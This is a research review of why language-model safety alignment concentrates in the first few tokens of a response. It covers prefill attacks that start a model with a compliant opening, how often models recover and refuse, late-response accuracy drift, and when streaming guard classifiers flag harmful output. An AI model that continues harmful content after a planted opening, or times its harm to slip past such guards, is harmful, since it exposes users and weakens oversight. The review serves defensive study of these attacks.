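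The gradient on a later token can be small because the outcome is already fixed by then, or because the model rarely reaches that token. In the example, the outcome after "Sure" is still open, and the gradient on the second token is small mainly because the probability of "Sure" is only 0.2. If training first cuts that probability to 0.01, the gradient on the second token falls from 0.018 to 0.0009, even though harm after "Sure" is exactly as likely as before. This calculation illustrates the RLHF half of Qi and colleagues' explanation.

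The distinction matters because the true optimum would not be shallow in this example. The distribution that minimises expected harm plus a KL penalty is the base model's distribution with the probability of each complete response $y$ multiplied by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$, then rescaled to sum to one. With $\lambda=5$, the probability of "Sure" falls from 20% to 2.6%, and the probability of harm after "Sure" falls from 90% to 5.7%. A model at that optimum would usually recover from a prefilled "Sure". The optimum keeps the base model's probabilities only where the outcome is already fixed.

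This agrees with the result of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues that an ideally trained model shifts its probabilities wherever a choice still affects the reward. Real training may never reach that ideal. The better the model becomes at avoiding "Sure", the less often it is trained on what to do after it, so progress on the second token becomes very slow. Better optimisation or different training text could still help in principle, which wouldn't be true if the outcome were fixed.

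The prefill results for Llama-2-7B-Chat suggest that rarity matters more for real models. After forty tokens of a harmful answer, 57% of the model's responses were harmful. If every request had a 57% chance of a harmful response, the outcome would be nearly as open as a coin toss. But the average would be the same if the model always complied with 57% of the requests and never with the rest, and then no outcome would still be open. Sampling many continuations for each request would distinguish these cases.

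The answer also depends on what the harm function counts as harmful. Suppose a response gives usable instructions for an attack and then apologises. If a judge counts the response as harmful because it contains the instructions, the horizon is at the last essential instruction, since no later apology can change the judgment. The horizon is near the end for a judge who is satisfied by the apology.

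Young treats the harm function as fixed and known, but acknowledges that developers use a learned reward model, which may have its own horizon. A reward model that scores responses mostly by their refusal phrases would have a very early horizon, wherever in the response the harm occurs. The theory also covers one prompt at a time, and a model could be deeply aligned on its training prompts but only shallowly on new ones.

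### Refusals that a base model can already finish

Lyu and colleagues start from the fact that base models tend to continue a refusal once they have begun one, which they call autoregressive consistency. Their strict definition requires that for every response in the alignment data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, and for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The definition is only meaningful if $t_c$ comes early, because any response meets it trivially when $t_c$ is the last position.

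The network's last layer produces a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits barely change the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues prove that the table of each probability's sensitivity to each logit has a squared size below $2\epsilon$.

They also assume that the logits can't respond to the weights faster than some rate $C$. The gradient of a late token's log-probability is then smaller than:

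$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, this is about $0.14\,C$. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both have gradients made up of such terms, so the first update mostly changes the opening.

They extend this argument to a whole training run by induction. If the first update barely changes the probabilities at late positions, the later text is still almost as predictable as before, so the second update barely changes those probabilities either. After a fixed number of updates, the aligned model's probabilities at late positions remain close to the base model's.

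The theorem requires a learning rate that gets smaller as the number of updates grows. In effect, this limits how far the weights can move in total, so the assumptions partly guarantee that the model stays close to the base model. The result is most convincing for brief, gentle fine-tuning and less so for the long training that developers give the models they release.

### How predictable the later tokens really are

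Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. As they expected, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but it levelled off at around 0.5, well below the near-certainty in the definition. They describe this as a "soft" version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many words would do equally well.

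That is a fair point about language, but it doesn't make the bound informative. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the formula gives $2C$, which is looser than the limit of about $1.4\,C$ that holds for any probabilities, so the theorem can't show whether late gradients are small.

In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is one minus that token's probability. If late tokens have an average probability of 0.5, their average gradient is half the largest possible, so by this measure a token in the opening can get a gradient at most twice that size. There are also many more late tokens. For example, one Llama-2-7B-Chat refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long.

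Training on these later tokens probably teaches the model wording. Partway through a refusal, a base model can put nearly all its probability on continuing to refuse, but still divide that probability among phrases that mention ethics, the law or its own programming. Fine-tuning on one of these phrasings makes it more likely without making the response any safer.

If every later token were almost certain, as the strict definition requires, the outcome would be almost certain too, and harm information would be close to zero, as Young's condition requires. But an outcome can be certain while the wording is still open, so Young's condition is the more realistic of the two for refusals. However, it describes the gradient of expected harm, while supervised fine-tuning minimises the improbability of one particular text. At the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured, neither theory explains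 why fine-tuning should leave the later positions alone.

Another possible reason is that the training examples agree at the opening and differ later. If thousands of refusals start with "I cannot", the updates from those opening words all point the same way and add up. Updates towards many different later wordings would partly cancel. Training would then change the opening most even if every late token were hard to predict.

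### Openings that the loss never covers

Whatever their size, gradients from late tokens in a refusal train the model to continue refusals, but don't directly train it to break off a harmful answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) proves this, in effect formalizing the explanation based on training data.

When a model trains on a refusal, the loss depends only on its next-token probabilities at each point in that refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that two models can therefore have exactly the same training loss even if one always recovers from a harmful opening absent from the training text and the other never does. Without a prefill, their refusal rates differ by at most the probability of reaching that opening. When that probability is tiny, ordinary tests will hardly ever reveal the difference in recovery, as in the two-factor case.

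DPO's loss does cover some harmful openings when its rejected response is a harmful answer, but there it only makes the next harmful token less likely. A second proof shows that the loss from this kind of penalty is the same whether the probability taken from that token goes to the start of a refusal or to another harmful phrase.

Both proofs assume that a model's probabilities after one text can change independently of its probabilities after another. Real networks don't meet this assumption because the same weights produce all the probabilities. Training on refusals may therefore affect recovery as a side effect. The proofs show only that the loss doesn't require this effect.

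Akhondzadeh and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after distributional adversarial training, which teaches refusals on a wide range of attacked requests. The model had largely learned one refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that." On harmful requests, the average log-probability per token of that sentence was 4 nats higher than in the original model, while that of a set of other ordinary refusals was 45.5 nats lower.

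Without a prefill, the model almost always refused. When its response started with eight tokens of a compliant answer, direct refusals disappeared. It complied in a minority of cases, but mostly it stopped abruptly or produced loops of out-of-place text. The model's refusal training was an extreme form, but the result is what one would expect if that training had not determined how to continue after a compliant opening.

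### Measuring divergence and recovery together

Young explains in an appendix that all positions share the same weights, so a change meant for the opening can also alter the probabilities at position 100. KL divergence there may then be above zero even though no gradient came from that position. Young calls this change incidental and predicts that it won't make the model better at recovering.

The proof is weaker than the prediction it is meant to support. It shows that the incidental change has zero covariance with expected harm beyond the horizon. But expected harm is constant there, so the same would be true of any change, including one that made "I'm sorry" far more likely. Experiments are needed to determine whether recovery improves.

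Young proposes one. Give the aligned model and its base model the same harmful text. At each position, measure the KL divergence between them and the probability that each of them starts to recover, for instance with "Sorry" or "I cannot". Three results would be informative:

| Late KL divergence | Late recovery, aligned against base | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | About the same | Separate parameters at each position |
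| Above zero | About the same | Shared weights with incidental change |
| Above zero | Higher in the aligned model | Neither version of the theory |

Lyu and colleagues' theory also predicts the first result, so this experiment can't distinguish it from the simpler version of Young's theory. Nobody appears to have published the full experiment, but two studies each cover almost half of it.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI requests. The KL divergence between them fell from about 1.8 at the first positions to about 0.5 at later ones. The paper attributes the smaller change at later positions to training that is left unfinished there. Because the divergence did not fall to zero, the result counts against the first row of the table.

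A late value above zero is easy to overinterpret. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which describes a safety training method for reasoning models, reports high KL divergence throughout the model's responses to a safety dataset and takes this to demonstrate a "deep and persistent change" in its reasoning and answers. If Young is right about incidental change, divergence alone can't establish that, and we would also need to know whether the model recovers more often.

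Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring recovery, though their study had a different purpose. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, they found and removed the weights that support harmful answers. As a baseline, they prefilled intact models with the beginning of a compliant answer. They recorded how often refusals or words of caution appeared, and had a classifier rate how harmful and usable each answer was on a scale from 0 to 1.

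| Model | Refusal or caution, base | Refusal or caution, after further training | Harm score, base | Harm score, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 35% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 87% | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40% | 87% | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33% | 87% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 23% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.70 |

In both Qwen models and in OLMo, further training made refusals after a harmful opening much more common and the answers less harmful. This appears to match the pattern in the third row of the table. The evidence for Llama is weak. Its refusal rate rose by 16 percentage points, but Mistral's rose by 17, even though Mistral's further training included no explicit safety training and its answers became more harmful. The refusal figures also come from keyword matching, which can overcount refusals.

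OLMo is especially useful because its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The rate of refusal or caution after the prefill was 50% just before supervised fine-tuning, 46% after it, 79% after DPO and 87% after reinforcement learning. So fine-tuning on good responses did not improve recovery, and the big gain came with DPO, the first stage whose loss also includes bad responses. This fits the argument about which text the loss covers, although Orgad and colleagues caution that they did not control the training and can't say that DPO itself was the cause. The harm score also rose from 0.28 to 0.45 during reinforcement learning, even as refusals became more common.

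These figures can't replace the experiment because they come from a single prefill condition and aren't broken down by position. Young could also reply that a short compliant opening ends before the harm horizon, where the theory allows training to have an effect.

The choice of base model complicates any version of the test. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to three recent base models without any attack. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the Llama model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%, possibly because their pretraining data already included safety examples. When a base model already refuses this often, low KL divergence late in a response may only mean that training had little left to change. Young makes a similar point, that a base model may already be safe at positions where alignment training has no effect.

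*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) also offers some evidence on whether deeper alignment needs a new objective. Its method kept the ordinary DPO loss but presented the training pairs from easy to hard and, between stages, replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. The starting models had been stripped of their safety training. The paper reports that this method extended alignment beyond the first few tokens and lowered the success rate of five attacks by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Updating the reference model changes what the loss measures, so the objective wasn't entirely fixed, but the method added no penalty for failing to recover and gave no position extra weight.

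## Is the quality of a response also settled early?

Most comparisons in preference training are between two ordinary answers and do not involve refusal. Training on them can still change the opening of a response more than the rest, perhaps because the better answer is already better in its first few sentences.

### Cutting off the ends

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shallow Preference Signals* by deleting the later part of every training response. They kept the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in both the preferred and the rejected response, then trained reward models, starting from Google's small Gemma-2B-it, on the shortened pairs. They evaluated the models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The score is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

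On Skywork, a dataset of about 80,000 pairs, dropping more than half of each response didn't lower the total score at all:

| RewardBench category | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.7% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Hard chat | 70.4% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Safety | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| Reasoning | 70.4% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
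| Total | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |

At 40%, the chat score is ten points lower and the reasoning score almost eleven points higher, changes that largely cancel in the total. The unweighted average of the four categories falls slightly, from 75.9% to 75.2%, so the reported improvement depends on how the total weights the categories.

The gain in reasoning also depends on the dataset. With a second dataset, RLHFlow, the reasoning score rose from 59.8% to 83.7% when the researchers kept half of each response, which more than explains the rise in the total score from 66.0% to 72.2%. With a third, UltraFeedback, the reasoning score fell from 70.6% to 66.8% when they kept 40%. Qi, Qiu and colleagues suggest that cutting removes noise. That may be true of some datasets, but the 24-point rise with RLHFlow seems more likely to come from a fault in the later halves of its responses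 than from a general tendency for quality to be settled early.

The safety row is nearly flat, as expected if refusals can be recognized from their opening words. But with the other two datasets, safety fell by six to seven points at 25%.

Language models wrote the responses in these datasets, so each ending may have followed from its beginning. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment on SHP, a dataset of responses written and compared by people. The total was 70.1% with full responses, 69.9% with the first 40% of each response and 67.1% with the first 25%, so the effect isn't limited to machine-written text.

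They also used the shortened Skywork pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a standard baseline on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% before this training and 24.9% after training on full responses. It was 25.2% with the first half, 24.9% with the first 40%, 23.5% with the first third and 21.1% with the first quarter. Training on full responses therefore raised the win rate by 3.4 points, while training on the first quarter did not raise it at all. The early part that matters is much longer here than it was for refusals, where five tokens of a harmful answer were enough to change many outcomes.

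### What a beginning gives away

You can usually tell from the first half of a response which answer people preferred, but that doesn't mean the preference was settled there. A careful writer tends to be careful throughout, so the second half might be just as informative. Qi, Qiu and colleagues kept only the beginnings of responses. Training on endings of the same length would help show whether the signal is concentrated at the start or repeated throughout.

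Truncation also preserves some superficial cues. If both responses lose 60% of their tokens, the longer one is still longer by the same ratio, so a reward model can still learn to favour length. Tone and formatting are usually visible from the first lines.

In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback's labels for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40% and 70.5% with the first 10%. Some qualities seem to show earlier than others. When the input was cut from the first 20% of a response to the first 10%, accuracy fell from 79% to 76% on honesty but from 81% to 64% on truthfulness. This may be because a reader can judge how confident a response sounds from its first sentence, but can't count a false claim against it until the claim appears.

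Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that using shortened data may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value. They call the result shallow and don't recommend the approach for improving alignment.

Reward models can also score unfinished responses, and those scores predict the final ones fairly well. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score for the first 100 tokens and the score for the whole response, but some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scored responses to 50 prompts one block of tokens at a time, and the correlation with the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Some rise is inevitable because each block brings the unfinished text closer to the full response. The first-block correlation is therefore more informative, and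 at 0.51 it leaves most of the variation in final scores unexplained.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example of how the score can still change partway through an answer. Its reward model gives a score at every token of a response to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" For the answer "It is Rome", the score dips over the first two words and jumps at the third. If the answer begins with "Rome" but then calls it the City of Love, the score falls again. A later mistake can still lower the score of an answer that opens well, and long answers have more room for mistakes.

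Researchers can also look for the preference signal by token frequency instead of position. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separated common tokens from rarer ones. A reward model given responses without their most frequent tokens still matched people's choices 61.4% of the time, and the rarer tokens carried more of the signal than the frequent ones.

### Using the trained model only at the start

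The decoding experiment in *Shallow Preference Signals* comes closer to testing cause and effect. A DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B generated the first $t$ tokens of each response, and the pre-DPO model generated the rest. The researchers varied $t$ and recorded the score from a separate reward model and the total KL divergence from the pre-DPO model. For comparison, they blended the two models' probabilities at every token, at various strengths.

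For a given amount of divergence, using the trained model only at the start scored higher than blending throughout. When the amount of change is limited, it is therefore efficient to make it in the opening. The rest of the response may still matter, because the comparison measured reward per unit of divergence, not whether either method matched the fully trained model.

In a second version of the experiment, the trained model wrote a token whenever its probabilities differed from the earlier model's by more than a set threshold, regardless of position. This also beat blending. The two models disagreed most near the start, which may be the main reason that having the trained model write the opening worked well.

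### Tokens where the model is uncertain

Research on mathematical reasoning has developed this alternative much further, usually by looking for uncertainty. The standard measure is the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\log\pi(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. More than half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens, which the paper calls forking tokens, were often words that can change the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait". The most predictable tokens completed a word or expression that had already begun.

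They then ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but updated the model using only the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each batch. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.7% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when training used every token. The 14-billion model averaged 64.4% compared with 61.4%, and the 8-billion model 54.2% compared with 53.7%. The smallest model did much worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens.

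Lyu and colleagues' softmax argument partly predicts this result, since it implies that leaving out nearly certain tokens has little effect. But the argument applies to any predictable token, early or late, and uncertain tokens appear throughout a long solution.

Reinforcement learning also tends to change these uncertain tokens most when it trains on all tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how far training had shifted its probabilities, with the most uncertain 10% of tokens accounting for 70.3% of the total shift. The sample was small, at 2,048 tokens from 32 mathematics problems. *Sparse but Critical* found that one training method mostly changed uncertain tokens, but another, with looser limits on each update, also overturned choices the base model had been confident about. On average, the changes were largest near the start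 of a response and rose slightly again at the end, where the model formats its answer, but in individual responses they were scattered throughout.

### Finding where an answer changes

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, not whether the answer depends on that token. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's", where entropy is high but the conclusion will be the same either way. To find out whether a token matters, one has to replace it and check whether the answer changes.

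Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, worked out a systematic way to do this, using GPT-3.5. Their method has five steps:

1. The model writes one response to a question, which serves as the base path.
2. At every position, the researchers list up to ten tokens that the model might have written there, leaving out any with a probability below 5%.
3. They put each of these tokens in place in turn and have the model finish the response 30 times.
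4. A second model reads off the final answer from each finished response. This gives a distribution of answers $o_{t,w}$ for each token $w$ at position $t$. Averaging these distributions, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, gives the distribution for the position as a whole:

$$o_t=\sum_{w}\pi(w\mid x,\,y_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

5. They measure how far $o_t$ has moved from its starting value at each position, and fit a statistical model that looks for abrupt jumps. A jump counts if the data favour at least one jump over none by a factor of more than nine.

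In one case, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the beginning of Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. After that, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at that position produced a completely different distribution of final answers.

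The method is closely related to Young's theory. If the only outcomes are "harmful" and "harmless", $o_t$ gives the expected harm just before token $t$, and the variance of $o_{t,w}$ across the possible tokens is the harm information at that position. Applying the method to refusals would directly measure the harm information at each position, for which the prefill experiments give only indirect evidence.

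The method takes about a million tokens of sampling per response, so Bigelow and colleagues analysed only 30 questions for each of seven tasks. With 30 continuations, the estimated share of an answer whose true share is 50% has a standard error of nine percentage points, which is too large to detect small effects. They also weighted each continuation by its own probability, which gives more probable continuations more influence than a simple count would.

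The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% on a task about tracking coin flips to 63% on one about joining the last letters of names. It was 43% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and about 30% on each of two sets of mathematics problems. In most of the other responses, the model favoured a single answer throughout, so the prompt had in effect determined that answer before the first token.

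When changes occurred, they often came late. In two mathematics sets and one set of trivia questions, most fell in the middle of the response. On three tasks, including MMLU, many came near the end. In one physics problem, the answer was still undecided when the model began to write the number, which had a 54% chance of starting with 9 and a 29% chance of starting with 8.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its responses were short. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model whose solutions averaged 144 sentences. They resampled whole sentences, 100 times each, and compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reversed an earlier step had the largest effect on the final answer.

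An easier test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gives a different result. Calculations appear to matter most, because the answer changes when the model does the arithmetic. But an earlier plan may already have made that arithmetic inevitable, so the answer can be settled well before this test reveals it.

### How much one uncertain token matters

Newer work suggests that most uncertain (high-entropy) tokens affect only the wording of a response. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that planning tokens usually have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are involved in planning.

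Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured how much the choice of one token changes the chance of a correct answer. They took 500 mathematics problems of medium difficulty for Qwen3-1.7B, picked a position in each solution from the most uncertain 5%, and sampled 128 continuations after each plausible next token. The chance of a correct answer differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points between the best and worst tokens, and the gap was at most about 14 points in nine cases out of ten.

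Even these gaps are partly sampling noise. With 128 continuations each, five tokens that all had a 50% chance of success would still show an average gap of about ten points, although the noise is smaller when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Some of the differences must be real, because Yang and colleagues could use the model's activations to predict, better than chance, which token would succeed more often. But an average uncertain token affects the outcome far less than "Mia" or the opening of a refusal does.

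Small effects can still add up. *Sparse but Critical* had a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, solve competition problems, but let its reinforcement-trained version choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. About 38 substitutions per response raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions removed the whole gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of substitutions grew, and no single point determined whether a solution succeeded.

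Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, compared position with disagreement directly. They paired a weak base model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the much stronger Qwen3-8B. The largest disagreements clustered about 5% of the way into a response, which seems to favour the opening. The researchers then let the stronger model write some of the tokens, choosing them in different ways, and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

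| Tokens written by the stronger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0% |
| The first 25% | 25.7% |
| A random 25% | 26.4% |
| About 4%, where the models disagreed most | 29.1% |
| About 13%, where the models disagreed most | 52.4% |
| All | 78.1% |

Giving the weak model a long expert opening helped no more than scattering the same number of expert tokens at random, except for a small advantage when the model got eight attempts at each problem. About half as many tokens, placed where the two models disagreed, doubled the weak model's accuracy, so it was capable of doing better. A base model that starts with a quarter of a good solution usually still gets the answer wrong, whereas one that starts with a few words of refusal nearly always goes on refusing.

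## What goes wrong later in a response that began well?

In late-response drift, a model's claims can become less accurate, it can stop following an instruction or format it had followed earlier, or it can produce harmful content after a harmless or cautious opening.

Even without drift, long responses also fail more often than short ones. If every sentence has a 1% chance of containing an error, a 50-sentence response has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, even though its last sentence is as reliable as its first. Showing drift therefore requires comparing error rates at different positions.

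Drift is especially hard to measure for instructions. A response can break a ban on bullet points anywhere, but it can exceed a word limit only near the end, so an overall compliance score is a poor measure of drift. Studies of factual accuracy can't replace direct measurement, because a model may follow a format perfectly while its claims become less accurate. The evidence below covers accuracy and harm, so it doesn't show how often models stop following instructions partway through a response.

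### Accuracy in longer answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer than correct ones. Perhaps length causes errors, but a model may also write more when it lacks the information to answer correctly.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, avoided this problem by asking GPT-4o for answers of different lengths about the same subjects. Their program split each answer into short single claims and searched Wikipedia, then Google, for support. As the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5% in biographies of 183 people, and from 98.1% to 96.9% in descriptions of 140 other subjects.

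These declines are small, and the program agreed with human annotators on only 89% of the claims they checked. Random mistakes wouldn't produce a steady fall. But obscure claims are harder to confirm online, so some of the fall may come from true statements the program couldn't verify.

In the biographies, the program found support for 97.1% of claims in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all the sentences after the first. Most of the drop came between the first and second sentences, probably because a biography opens with easy facts such as nationality and profession.

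### Why later claims are less accurate

Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that errors later in a response build on earlier ones. The correlation between errors in neighbouring claims was only about 0.1, and it was almost zero for claims further apart. They also introduced errors into the first sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points in the first sentence but by only 0.5 in the second, and across all the later sentences it rose slightly.

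A wrong birth date is a mild test, since little else in a biography depends on it. Errors could spread much further in a chain of reasoning, where each step uses the previous one.

Another explanation is that accuracy falls as the preceding text grows. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write a section on a person's early or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career, and scored only the career section. Its accuracy stayed between about 92% and 93% whether the first section had 100 words or more than 400. This is close to a direct test of position, because only the starting point of the scored section changed, while its topic and length stayed the same. The test can't rule out an effect after several thousand words.

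The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. To test this without changing the total length, the researchers compared 400-word answers about one part of a person's life with 400-word answers that gave 200 words to each of two parts. They pooled the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Answers on two topics were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate. For early life and personal life, for example, accuracy was 85.4% when an answer covered both topics and 82.5% when it covered only one.

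GPT-4o probably starts with the facts it recalls most reliably and fills the remaining space with details it recalls less reliably. If so, late claims are less accurate mainly because they are harder, rather than because of their position. But Zhao and colleagues inferred this from the answers without measuring what the model could recall, and the three tests of causes used only one model and only biographies.

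### Summaries with the source in view

Running out of known facts should matter much less when the model has the source document in front of it. Yet Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that accuracy can still fall towards the end. They asked four models to summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, divided each summary into fifths, and scored how well the document supported the claims in each part. A perfect score is 1. For Wikipedia documents of 7,000 tokens, the long summaries scored as follows:

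| Model and method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summarising in pieces | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Llama's last fifth scored about ten points below the average of the other four. In another experiment at the same document length, the gap was 7.5 points, which gives some idea of the noise. Mistral had no consistent decline: its last fifth ranged from 2.3 points above the average of the rest to 5.5 points below, depending on document length. This suggests that a late position alone isn't enough to make claims unreliable.

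The decline also doesn't seem inherent to summarising. On news articles, Llama's scores fell below 0.6 at the end, while scores for human-written summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered. However, the scoring method compares each claim with one part of the document at a time, so a correct closing statement that combines several passages could get a low score.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models attend more to their own text and less to the source as they write. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the final sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, while Mistral treated all three about equally. But this is a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways.

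The second row of the table is more informative because it comes from an intervention. When Llama summarised the document in pieces and then merged the results, the gap shrank from 10.3 to 2.0 points. A long summary can therefore end about as accurately as it begins, at least when the model handles less source text at once. Another method, which adjusts how strongly the source influences each token, improved the first four fifths of the summary but left the last at 0.64.

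Something similar may happen when models describe images. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that they made more errors about objects later in the description, and proposes that context is a deeper cause than length.

The GPT-4o biographies and the long summaries all came from models released in 2024, so the size of the decline may be quite different in current models. Topic and task explain more of the decline than position does, but plotting errors against position alone can't separate these causes.

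### Finding where harm starts

A single label for a whole response can't show when it became harmful. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 requests and responses with a label for every token. They first tried to identify harmful words by comparing the probabilities from an uncensored model and an aligned version of it, but a manual check showed that the labels weren't good enough. The words that alignment makes less likely are evidently not a reliable guide to which words are harmful.

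A language model judged each sentence, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence was labeled harmful. In harmful responses to harmful requests, 46% of sentences and 33% of words got this label. The harmful words were spread roughly evenly over the response. This doesn't show that harm often starts late, because responses that are harmful from beginning to end would give the same spread.

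A team at Ant Group checked these labels by hand and found them noisy, according to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). A word such as "mix" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the sentence. For its own dataset, SingStreamBench, the team labelled the first sentence of each response, then the first two sentences together, and so on. Harm starts at the first sentence that makes the text so far unsafe. People verified a core set of 210 examples.

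The team also observed that most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in its own training data had any safe text before the harm.

This figure is weak evidence about ordinary use because many of the responses came from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering a harmful request immediately. FineHarm has a similar limitation, since only 160 of its roughly 12,800 harmful responses followed a harmless request.

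Some responses do become harmful after a safe opening. One FineHarm response warns that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then follows the word "However" with a step-by-step guide. But researchers mostly have to construct such cases. SingStreamBench puts safe background text in front of a harmful answer, and half of the unsafe responses in HaloGuard's second training set have a safe opening that was written separately. These examples can test whether a safety system detects late harm, but they can't show how often an aligned model produces it, and there is little evidence on that.

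### How soon a guard raises the alarm

A guard is a separate classifier that monitors a response, often while the model is still writing it. Li and colleagues trained one that stopped about half of FineHarm's harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. These responses average about 21 sentences, so the first tenth is roughly two sentences.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, counted how many unsafe responses several guards had flagged after a given number of sentences. The table compares their own guard with an existing one, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, on three sets of responses:

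| Responses | Guard | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 6 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SentGuard | 76% | 84% | 93% |
| BeaverTails | Qwen3Guard | 65% | 77% | 89% |
| Safe-RLHF | SentGuard | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Safe-RLHF | Qwen3Guard | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| WildGuardTest | SentGuard | 83% | 89% | 94% |
| WildGuardTest | Qwen3Guard | 34% | 53% | 67% |

The share of WildGuardTest responses flagged after one sentence varies greatly from guard to guard, so it can't depend only on when the responses became harmful. The score also counts any flag on an unsafe response as a success, even if the harmful part hasn't begun.

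Guards do flag harm too early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses where it was easy to find. Both Qwen3Guard and the guard from Li and colleagues tended to flag harm before that token. The figures for FineHarm therefore probably overstate how early harm appears.

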